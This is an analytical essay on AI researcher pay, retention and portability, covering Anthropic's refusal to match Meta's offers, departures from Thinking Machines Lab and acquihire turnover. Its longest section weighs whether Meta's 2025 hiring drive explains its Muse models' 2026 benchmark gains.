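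Fairness can also save a lab a lot of money. Suppose 20 equally good researchers earn $2 million a year each, and Meta offers one of them $10 million. Matching that offer costs $8 million a year, while giving all 20 the same raise costs $160 million. If the lab matches the offer but leaves the other 19 at $2 million, they have good reason to get offers of their own, as Google's staff did when Google competed with Facebook. If the lab reliably refuses to match, nobody has a reason to collect offers just to get a raise, and the policy works as long as few people leave.

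The refusal doesn't seem to mean that Anthropic thought the researchers weren't worth the money. 宁明亮 reported that its co-founder Ben Mann confirmed Meta was making such offers and called them cheap compared with the value the company was creating. The refusal also isn't evidence that people will work at Anthropic for low pay, since its average pay is more than a million dollars a year.

Anthropic's shares were also rising fast. Investors valued the company at $170 billion around the time of Amodei's remarks and at $965 billion by late May 2026. Someone with $2 million in unvested shares who turned down $10 million from Meta would have held shares worth about $11.4 million less than a year later, before dilution. In hindsight, staying would have paid better even for someone with no interest in Anthropic's mission.

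Nobody could be sure of that in 2025, but employees may have expected it. When Anthropic later let its staff sell shares, they were reluctant to sell, according to 宁明亮. They may have believed in the company's work, or they may have expected the share price to rise. These motives are hard to separate at a company whose employees think it is building something enormously valuable.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's share price wasn't the only reason its staff stayed. SignalFire published its retention figures in May 2025, before Meta's offers and before most of the rise in Anthropic's value. OpenAI's value was also growing quickly, yet it kept a much smaller share of its recruits. But OpenAI also went through a leadership crisis in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Sam Altman, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Anthropic's mission.

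Anthropic's stock market listing offers a better test. People who received shares when trading opened soon lost money on them, while colleagues who joined in early 2025 still had enormous gains. When rivals make similar offers, the two groups should leave at similar rates if people stay for the mission, but the recent recruits should leave first if people stay mostly for the shares.

### Recruits who come for the money

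The rising value of Anthropic's shares helps it keep people, but it also changes who wants to join. When Anthropic was small and its shares were risky, a researcher with a better-paid alternative had to care about the work to accept a job there. By mid-2026, a recruit could expect both very high pay and shares in a company that was about to go public, so accepting an offer no longer revealed much about their motives. Amodei's reported concern about people who come for the money fits this change, but Axios heard of it from a single unnamed source, and nobody has published a measure of how recruits' motives have changed.

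The concern matters more because Anthropic has hired so quickly. If nearly three quarters of its researchers arrived within a year, even a modest difference between them and earlier recruits could change the company. People who joined for money may be excellent researchers, but they have less reason to stay if the share price falls, and they may be less willing to accept decisions that put safety ahead of profit.

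Anthropic's matching of charitable donations may help a little here. It makes the company more attractive only to people who plan to give money away, whereas a higher salary appeals to almost everyone. The $2 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that many employees, or a few very rich ones, plan to give.

### Recruiting on public-sector pay

Some employers have to attract researchers with something other than money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recruits in London on civil service pay. No civil servant earns close to what OpenAI pays its average employee in Britain.

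*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the institute with the European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on AI, and describes the difficulty of offering competitive pay as a major barrier to recruiting technical staff. The AI Office can't match private companies' salaries, and it pays less than even similar public institutions. The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plan for getting computing power is unclear.

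A researcher may accept a large pay cut to work on public safety but still choose the government that pays the most. Public employers therefore compete with each other on pay, even though the labs pay far more. The British institute offers both better pay and better computing, so if it recruits more successfully than the AI Office, we won't know which of the two mattered.

Non-profits are in between. METR, which tests what AI models can do, pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles such as research engineer. Someone who earns $340,000 there and could earn Anthropic's average of about $1.28 million gives up around $940,000 a year. They may value METR's work, or dislike the labs', by at least that much, or they may care more about living near their family. Other METR staff may not have offers from the labs. A public or non-profit employer, like the lab that forbids publishing, only needs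 to attract enough researchers who care unusually little about what it doesn't offer.

### Why co-founders left Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab gave its founders nearly everything researchers say they want. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it with a group of well-known colleagues, and it raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Its founders had senior titles, a say in what the company built, and presumably large stakes in it.

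By April 2026, nine members of Thinking Machines' founding group had left. Five went to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The company reportedly dismissed one of them, Barret Zoph, who immediately rejoined OpenAI, so not every departure was a failure to keep someone.

Money probably explains the most famous case, Andrew Tulloch's move to Meta from Thinking Machines, which he co-founded. He first turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The Next Web puts the eventual package at a reported $1.5 billion over six years. That is an eighth of investors' July 2025 valuation of Thinking Machines, and probably far more than his unvested shares were worth. A stake in a company keeps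 someone there only if a rival can't afford to replace it. His initial refusal suggests that something besides money also mattered, at least for a while.

Computing power may have played a part too. Fortune (2026) noted that young labs have few customers, so they can use most of their chips for research, but they may struggle to get as many chips as they want. Nvidia gives priority to its largest buyers. Even founders who are free to choose their experiments can't run ones that need more chips than the company has. Each founder who left also took away a colleague the others had come to work with.

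Some researchers who went back to a large lab later left it too. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, a list compiled from press reports, shows Zoph moving to Google DeepMind in August 2026. It also shows Luke Metz, who had returned to OpenAI with Zoph, moving to Meta.

The co-founder title was supposed to make the job attractive, but Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Neither reason involved pay or chips.

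## Whether a hired researcher performs as well at a new employer

Portability is how much of a person's performance carries over to a new employer. A lab that hires a researcher for their past results may get less than it expected, because the researcher leaves behind the colleagues, tools, data and computing that helped them succeed. Most recruits also have to get to know their new colleagues and learn how they work, though Lilian Weng already knew many of OpenAI's people and how they worked when she rejoined.

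### What a researcher leaves behind

Suppose a researcher adds $10 million a year to the value of a lab's models. Of that, $3 million comes from the researcher's own ability, $5 million is what any competent researcher would add with the lab's computing, data and tools, and $2 million comes from knowing the colleagues and the code well. The table shows what the researcher would add at other labs, if getting to know a new lab takes two years.

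| Where the researcher works | First year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same lab as before | $10 million | $10 million |
| Equally well-equipped lab, moving alone | $8 million | $10 million |
| Equally well-equipped lab, moving with part of the team | $9 million | $10 million |
| Worse-equipped lab, moving alone | $6 million | $8 million |
| Better-equipped lab, moving alone | $10 million | $12 million |

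The hiring lab already has its own computing and tools, which any competent recruit could use. It should therefore pay this researcher at most $3 million a year more than an ordinary one, even though the researcher's results at the old lab were worth $10 million. In practice, the researcher's contribution is hard to separate from that of the computing and tools, because a very good researcher may get more out of the same computers.

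### Star analysts who changed banks

The best evidence on whether performance carries over to a new employer comes from Wall Street. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if they appeared in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking, which is based on professional investors' votes. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list.

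Analysts should find it easy to change employers because they usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

Analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average after they changed employers and had not recovered five years later. The fall was largest among those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for only two years, and those who moved from a smaller bank to a bigger one often did no worse. Analysts who brought colleagues with them did better than those who moved alone. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a 2008 study by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, found no significant decline among analysts who moved with teammates or to a stronger firm.

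One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. A stronger bank can replace that help, and teammates who move with the analyst can bring some of it.

Analysts who moved to bigger banks did no better than before, but the researcher in the table eventually gains from better equipment. The ranking may not show some of the analysts' improvement, since an analyst already ranked first can't rise.

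The 20% figure may also overstate the harm done by moving. Banks tend to recruit analysts after an unusually good year, and many would have slipped in the ranking even if they had stayed. That pattern can't easily explain why the fall depended on the new bank's resources, unless the analysts who went to smaller banks were already in decline. Only 46% of those who moved did poorly the following year.

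A recruit's performance also depends on what the new employer hires them to do. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* found that analysts hired to start a new activity suffered a lasting decline in performance, while those hired to strengthen an existing one suffered only a short decline. If AI researchers are similar, a lab with no robotics team should expect less from a famous robotics researcher than a lab that already has a team.

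Many of the analysts didn't stay long enough to recover. About 36% left the bank that had hired them within three years, and another 29% left in the next two. Investors seem to have expected disappointment, because a bank's shares fell by 0.74% on average, a loss of $24 million, when it announced that it had hired a star. Stars earned $2 million to $5 million a year at the time. Groysberg and colleagues suggested that investors expected the bank to overpay this star and others.

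Changing employers may hurt AI researchers' performance more than it hurt analysts', because AI research depends heavily on private code and very large computers. But a researcher who leaves a university or small start-up for a frontier lab is making the kind of move that hurt analysts least.

### What a star adds to colleagues' work

Some of a star researcher's value shows up in other people's work. This is hard to measure when a star changes jobs, because stars may leave groups that are already in trouble. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar people whose star co-authors were still alive.

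After a star died, their co-authors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. Each star had about 47 co-authors in the data, so the combined loss was about the normal output of two to four co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star lost the most. Those whose star had been especially well connected to research funders lost no more than others, which suggests co-authors missed the star's ideas more than the star's contacts. Azoulay and colleagues also found that sharing a research topic with the star mattered more than working in the same place. A lab that hires a star will therefore probably benefit most if it already has people working on the same problems.

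A researcher who moves to a rival lab can still talk to old colleagues, but they can't freely discuss secret work, so the old lab may lose almost as much as it would if the researcher had died. The new lab won't necessarily gain as much as the old one loses. Groysberg and colleagues reported that a star's arrival often hurt the new team's performance for several years, partly because colleagues resented the star's pay and extra resources.

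### Buying a whole team

A lab can keep colleagues together by hiring all of them. In an acquihire, a company buys another company, or licenses its technology, mainly to hire its staff. The buyer gets people who already work well together and doesn't have to find out which of them were most responsible for the team's results.

But many people who join a company through an acquisition soon leave. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used American census records to study 230,000 people who changed employers through about 3,700 acquisitions of young technology companies. Of these people, 34% left within the first year after the acquisition year, compared with 12% of similar people the same buyers had hired in the usual way. The gap narrowed in later years.

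If a lab pays $100 million for a team of 20 and loses 34% of them, the 13 or so who remain have cost it roughly $7.6 million each instead of $5 million. The lab loses an even larger share of the team's working relationships, nearly 60%, because 20 people form 190 pairs of colleagues and 13 people form only 78.

Kim thinks acquired workers leave because they didn't choose their new employer. Founders and investors usually decide on a sale, and other staff may not hear about it until it is announced. Acquired workers were much more likely to leave when their start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, which Kim judged by how often each company's former employees later joined start-ups. The same mismatch made no difference to whether ordinary recruits left, as they had known what they were joining. High earners left more often than low earners, so the buyer may lose the people it wanted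 most.

The records don't separate resignations from dismissals, although Kim left out anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters. The main results also leave out founders and other very early employees, who are often the people an AI lab most wants. Founders usually have a say in the sale, but they can still leave soon afterwards, as Noam Shazeer did after Google's licensing deal.

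A lab can avoid part of the problem by recruiting team members individually, so that each decides whether to come. The two AlphaFold researchers who followed John Jumper to Anthropic presumably wanted to be there. In *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, Kim (2024) found that companies got better at keeping acquired staff after several acquisitions. Kim also found that many of the people who leave start new companies, some of which compete with the buyer.

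A company may also buy a whole team to keep it from a rival, just as a lab may bid for a single researcher for that reason. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, use a model to show that such purchases can leave talented people where they are less useful. But buying a team keeps its members from the rival only while they stay, and a third of them may be free to join that rival within a year or so.

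### When a recruit's knowledge is worth more than their work

A lab may also hire someone for what they already know. 华尔街见闻 reported that Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe". It includes how large to make a model, how to mix the training data and which tricks work. It also includes failed experiments, which companies rarely publish, and the settings that work in both small tests and very large runs.

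Suppose a lab plans ten experiments at $10 million each to find the best mix of data, and a recruit knows from their last job that seven of them will fail. The lab saves $70 million, even if the recruit contributes nothing else. A second recruit from the same team would save nothing more. The knowledge also loses value as methods change, so it could justify a large one-time payment but not a very high salary for years.

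Analysts' performance suffered most when they moved to weaker employers, but a weaker AI lab has the most to learn from a recruit who has worked at a leading one. The researcher may be worth more than their salary even if they do worse work there, provided the lab has enough computing power to use the methods they bring.

The reported moves between Chinese companies fit this account. 华尔街见闻 credits Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance with laying the foundation for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. In 2026, Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, joined Moonshot AI and was later listed as a co-author on the technical report for its K3 model. An industry source said Cheng had mainly worked on training K3 to write code as an agent, which was one of Zhipu's strengths. But ByteDance and Moonshot had many other researchers, so neither case shows how much difference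 one person made.

An employee of another large company said their company was copying ByteDance's data operation by recruiting a counterpart for each job, at double the pay. Some candidates describe their team's methods in interviews, so a rival can learn some of them without making an offer. 华尔街见闻 called interviews the most frequent source of technical leaks.

Statistical evidence also suggests that knowledge moves with AI workers, though mostly at companies that don't train frontier models. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied job moves between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from others that had invested in AI, and the gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring ordinary IT workers. However, the AI recruits brought little benefit unless they came from companies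 with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that these companies produce generalists, whose knowledge is easier to use elsewhere.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Employers can't always use what their recruits know, because some of it may legally belong to the old employer. Judge Rita Lin twice dismissed xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former xAI staff. She ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

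Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, makes more specific allegations, though they concern hardware rather than methods for training AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that former employees used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop devices and to learn more from Apple staff who came for interviews. Apple also alleges that they told new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving the company. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further allegation that employees brought prototypes to "show and tell" interviews.

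OpenAI denies the claims, saying in *apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It has also accused one of its former employees of taking confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

No court has decided whether Apple's allegations are true. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information during the case and to collect copies of data from 14 employees' devices. *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction.

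More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in the article that hiring them was not illegal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they took confidential documents and it is using them. A victory for Apple could therefore make labs more careful about files and prototypes without doing much to stop knowledge from spreading. A researcher who remembers that a certain data mix failed can avoid suggesting it at the new lab without the old one finding out.

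### Why fewer papers don't mean less research

Studies of AI researchers who change jobs mostly count papers and citations. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that after researchers moved from universities to companies, their influence, measured by citations, rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed.

The early rise may mean that the researchers did better work with more computing power. But a famous employer can also bring a paper more attention, and some papers that appear just after a move describe work done before it. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because other researchers can't cite work that a company keeps secret. Jurowetzki and colleagues saw the decline as a sign that AI knowledge was becoming private, not that researchers were getting worse.

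The census study found that people who moved to industry published fewer papers, but they could have become either more or less productive, because companies may restrict what researchers publish. Suppose a university researcher gets 10 useful results a year and publishes 8. At a company with better computers, the same person gets 12 but is allowed to publish only 3. Their publications would fall by 62.5% while their useful output rose by 20%. The extra patents from people who moved don't show whether they became more productive either, because companies have more reason than universities to apply for patents.

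A lab could learn more from its own records by checking whether a recruit's proposals improved its models as often as those of existing staff with the same computing budget. It would have to do this for several years, since the performance of analysts who moved between similar banks took two years to recover. Outsiders can judge only the models a lab releases, which also depend on hundreds of other people and on how much computing the lab can afford.

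## Meta's recruitment drive of 2025 and its results

Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 is the closest thing to a public test of the effects of top pay. The company had fallen behind its rivals and hired dozens of researchers within a few months, some for enormous pay packages. It has since released a series of models that outsiders can evaluate. But the test is a poor one, because Meta changed almost everything else about its AI work at the same time.

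### Where Meta started

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Meta said the mid-sized model, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Users were unimpressed, and the models did poorly on independent tests (Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*). Meta had reported scores from special versions tuned for well-known benchmarks, but released different versions to the public. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit". Meta then released no new language model for a year.

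The low starting point makes the later recovery harder to interpret. Researchers had liked the earlier Llama 3 models, so Llama 4 may have been an unusually bad result for the old team. Companies often do better after an unusually bad result, even if they change nothing.

### What Meta offered

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, in June 2025. The stake cost $14.3 billion and came without voting rights. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

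Meta's $14.3 billion paid for both Wang and nearly half of a company that the deal valued at about $29 billion. The price of hiring Wang is the difference between what Meta paid and what the stake would have been worth without him, which outsiders can't easily estimate. Wang was also a start-up founder rather than a veteran researcher, as Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) points out, so the deal is weak evidence of what top researchers cost.

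That summer, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even higher annual pay. Meta told its staff, in remarks that later leaked, that only a few leadership roles came with packages of that size and that the total combined several kinds of pay, not just a signing bonus, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). The two companies therefore disagreed less about the size of the largest packages than about how much was paid upfront. That matters for retention because people who leave early may be able to keep money they have already received.

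The $250 million package went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had first turned down $125 million, according to Oneindia. Deitke accepted after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met him in person and doubled the offer, with $100 million guaranteed in the first year. This is the clearest sign in the recruitment drive that more money changed someone's mind, although the meeting may have helped.

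If the $250 million covers four years, Deitke would give up $150 million by leaving after one year. With equal annual payments, that amount would be $187.5 million, so the large first-year payment makes Deitke cheaper for a rival to hire away.

The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Boss Hunting reported that Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any package depended on the share price rising. Tulloch refused the offer, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). The *Journal*'s $1.5 billion figure was for the offer he refused,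 though some reports, including The Next Web's, give it as the package he accepted.

Most recruits were offered far less. Williams cites a *New York Times* report that engineers' packages were typically in the middle tens of millions of dollars. According to 智东西, ordinary AI engineers earned between $186,000 and $3.2 million a year at Meta and between $212,000 and $2.5 million at OpenAI. Outside the small group Zuckerberg pursued, Meta's pay was similar to OpenAI's.

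### Who joined and who refused

Williams reported that Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers by August 2025. Its recruits included Jiahui Yu from OpenAI, one of 11 key people Zuckerberg named in a July memo, and Ruoming Pang from Apple. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* reported that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten of them. The number of recruits from OpenAI later passed 20.

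Not everyone Meta contacted received an offer, so ten out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a low acceptance rate. Some may have ignored the message, and Meta may have lost interest in others after speaking to them. To learn how researchers responded to pay, we would need to know how many got a firm offer and how much it was.

Thinking Machines Lab was the most striking case of people turning Meta down. Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, and none of them left at first, but by April 2026 Meta had hired five members of the start-up's founding group, including Tulloch. The technology writer M.G. Siegler had taken the initial refusals as damning evidence that Meta couldn't pay some people enough to join. The refusals showed only that these employees preferred their other options at the time, and those options can get worse, especially at a young company that is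 losing its founders.

Besides the pay Meta offered, Zuckerberg promised candidates unlimited computing power, 智东西 reported. For someone at a start-up short of chips, that could have mattered as much as the money.

In October 2025, Meta laid off about 600 people from its older AI units, about 12 times the number of star researchers it was known to have hired. The recruitment drive therefore mostly changed who worked on AI at Meta. If the company chose well, both the hiring and the layoffs could have raised the average ability of its researchers. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't know how good the 600 were.

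### The first model

The new team began work on a model code-named Avocado. The team finished pretraining it by the end of December 2025 and planned to release it in March. But Meta delayed the release because Avocado did worse than the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in Meta's own tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to a *New York Times* report that Williams cites.

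Meta released the model as Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. Given the history of Llama 4, independent scores are more useful than Meta's own. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of about ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) reports a score of 52, far above Llama 4 Maverick's 18. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark came fourth, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which both scored 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53.

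The jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates what the new team achieved. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whereas Maverick answered immediately. Rivals already had reasoning models, so part of the gain came from adopting a technique that others had shown to work. Muse Spark also scored 47 in coding to GPT-5.4's 57, and Meta acknowledged that it lagged there and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

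### How later models compared with rivals

Meta then released new versions quickly. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July, nine points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The index had changed since April, so scores from the two dates can't be compared directly. On the July index, the original Muse Spark scored 43 and GPT-5.4 dropped from 57 to 51. The gap between them grew from five points to eight, although neither model had changed.

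Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave the August version a score of 54, which tied Meta for third place among American labs. In September, the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to selected partners, scored 62, behind only Anthropic's models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The public version scored 61 and cost $0.55 per task to run, less than any other model that scored 59 or more.

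On September 8, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can send emails and shop online for users who allow it to. In October, Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026), but only subscribers to Meta's coding tool could use it. The more widely available Muse Wonder scored 52.

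This was the closest Meta came to first place. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, 60% of which is based on tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore can't have scored more than 50, although it ranked first on a test of work with professional documents. The next day, Google took first place with a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

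| Date in 2026 | Meta's best model on the index | Meta's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full (subscribers only) | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Late October, new index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 | 14 |

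The last row leaves out Muse Wonder Full because its exact score on the new index is unclear. In early December, Muse Wonder was still the highest-scoring Meta model listed in Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, with 44. It ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and behind the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46.

Meta's models did worse on the new index, which gives more weight to difficult coding and scientific work and may suit Anthropic's and OpenAI's models better. Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost ground, falling from three points behind the leader to 12. Meta's drop therefore does not show that the company had tuned its models for the public tests, though that is a natural suspicion after Llama 4.

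Meta does better on cost. Its small model Muse Ember, released in November, scored 36 on the index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026). Low cost may be worth more than a few extra points to a company that wants to offer AI to billions of people.

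### How long the recruits stayed

Ruoming Pang left for OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months at Meta and before it had released anything the new team made. Jiahui Yu, who led the work on models that handle images, video and sound, left in August to start a company, 14 months after joining and four months after Muse Spark came out.

Tulloch announced his departure on September 9, about ten months after he had joined. He had put it off until the Muse assistant launched, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). He went to Anthropic to make its models faster and cheaper to train and run, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). Tulloch had reportedly refused a billion dollars from Meta before he joined it, and Anthropic had publicly declined to match Meta's offers.

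These three prominent departures don't show that the recruits were unusually quick to leave. Meta was losing about a fifth of its research scientists each year, and at that rate around ten of the 50 recruits would have left within 12 months. The press reports only well-known departures, so the true number could be higher or lower than ten.

Some researchers were still joining Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported that Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined from OpenAI in August. By then, Meta had a competitive model to show him, which it had lacked the previous summer.

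Short stays hurt Meta less if it mainly needed the recruits' knowledge, such as what Yu learned leading research on OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.1. But Pang and Tulloch could also take what they had learned at Meta to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether the hires caused the recovery

Meta went from a widely mocked model to second place on a leading index in 18 months. High pay for researchers may explain the improvement, but several other changes could also explain it.

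The largest factor besides recruitment is computing power. Meta committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of electricity. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta attributes the models' better performance on unfamiliar tasks to their larger, stronger base models. The company also rebuilt its training software and its methods for choosing data. More than 1,000 doctors helped it prepare medical training material, and in March 2026 it set up a separate engineering group to supply its models with better data.

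Meta says its new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing, Kahn reported. If that's right, more computing can't fully explain Meta's progress, which suggests that better ideas mattered too. The recruits are an obvious source of those ideas. However, nobody outside Meta has confirmed the figure, and the whole field was finding more efficient methods over the same year. Some of those methods were public, so the old team could have used them too.

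A lab could evidently catch up without paying anyone $250 million. In early June 2026, only two labs had a model that scored above 50 on the index. By mid-July, six did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Meta was one of them, with 51. Moonshot AI reached 57 a week after Meta's release, though leading Chinese start-ups were paying their key people packages of around $1.4 million, a tiny fraction of Meta's largest offers.

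This comparison is also limited because Moonshot had kept unusually many of its staff and had not recently had a failure like Llama 4. Meta had lost credibility with researchers and wanted a new team within months, so it may have had to pay more than a lab that could take years to train its own people.

Even if the recruits were responsible for the recovery, Meta might not have needed to pay them so much. Some might have come for half as much because they wanted the computing power or a senior role. Deitke's two offers suggest that he would not have. Pay seems to have mattered less to Tulloch, who refused an enormous offer and later accepted one whose size nobody has published.

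### Whether the remaining gap means the hires failed

In December 2026, Meta still didn't have the best model. A critic could fairly say that the most expensive research team ever assembled ought to have done better. Williams argued in April that money might not buy skill in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior and resourcefulness. Meta's weakness at coding and long tasks was consistent with that view, but its sharp improvement on such tasks over the summer is less so.

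Meta's rivals were also improving. GPT-5.4 was joint first in April, and on the July index it scored 51 while the new leader scored 60, so the best available model had improved by about nine points in three months. Meta's best model improved by eight points over the same period, from 43 to 51, which was rapid progress but left it slightly further behind. Meta's rank also depends on its competitors, several of which were spending heavily on researchers and computing, so it doesn't show how far behind Meta would have been without the new team.

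Rankings also change too quickly for one date to settle the question. Google had no model above 50 in mid-July but was first by late October. Meta would have looked much weaker in March, when Avocado was late, than in mid-October, when Muse Wonder Full was two points from the top.

The recruits have also had little time to show results. Most joined between June and August 2025, and the team finished pretraining its first model by December. Meta made that model small and fast, mainly to check its methods before training anything larger. Muse Wonder, the first to use a much larger base model, came out only in October 2026. If the recruits need two years to settle in, as Wall Street analysts did after moving between similar banks, many have yet to reach their best.

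Hiring them may also have caused problems that benchmarks don't measure. Ars Technica described criticism of Wang's lack of experience, early research problems and difficult internal politics. Rivals such as OpenAI also began paying more to keep their staff, so Meta probably had to pay more for the later recruits than for the first.

### What the hires cost compared with computing

Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States on AI over three years, according to MediaPost. The table compares this with three rough estimates of the cost of 50 recruits over the same period. The estimates assume that each package pays out evenly over four years and that everyone stays.

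| Assumption | Cost over three years | Share of $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Packages average $50 million | $1.9 billion | 0.3% |
| Packages average $300 million | $11.3 billion | 1.9% |
| Packages average $300 million, and the Scale AI stake is worthless | $25.6 billion | 4.3% |

The first estimate is closest to the typical packages reported in the press, and equals about three and a half days of Meta's planned spending. The second assumes everyone received the largest four-year package that *Wired* reported. The third is deliberately extreme, because Meta still owns 49% of Scale AI.

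On the first estimate, the recruits pay for themselves if they make the $600 billion 0.3% more productive than the people Meta could have hired at ordinary pay would have made it. The calculation assumes that the computing is worth what it costs, which is far from certain. It also leaves out raises for existing staff who wanted to match the newcomers' pay, and the work Meta lost while it reorganised.

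Meta's shares rose 6% on the day it released Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $90 billion, many times the cost of the recruits. But a share price responds to everything that happens that day, and investors were valuing the model and the computing behind it, not just the researchers.

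Meta was spending so much on computing that it didn't need to be confident the hires would work out. At the lowest cost in the table, it would break even if the hires had a one-in-ten chance of making that spending 3% more productive.
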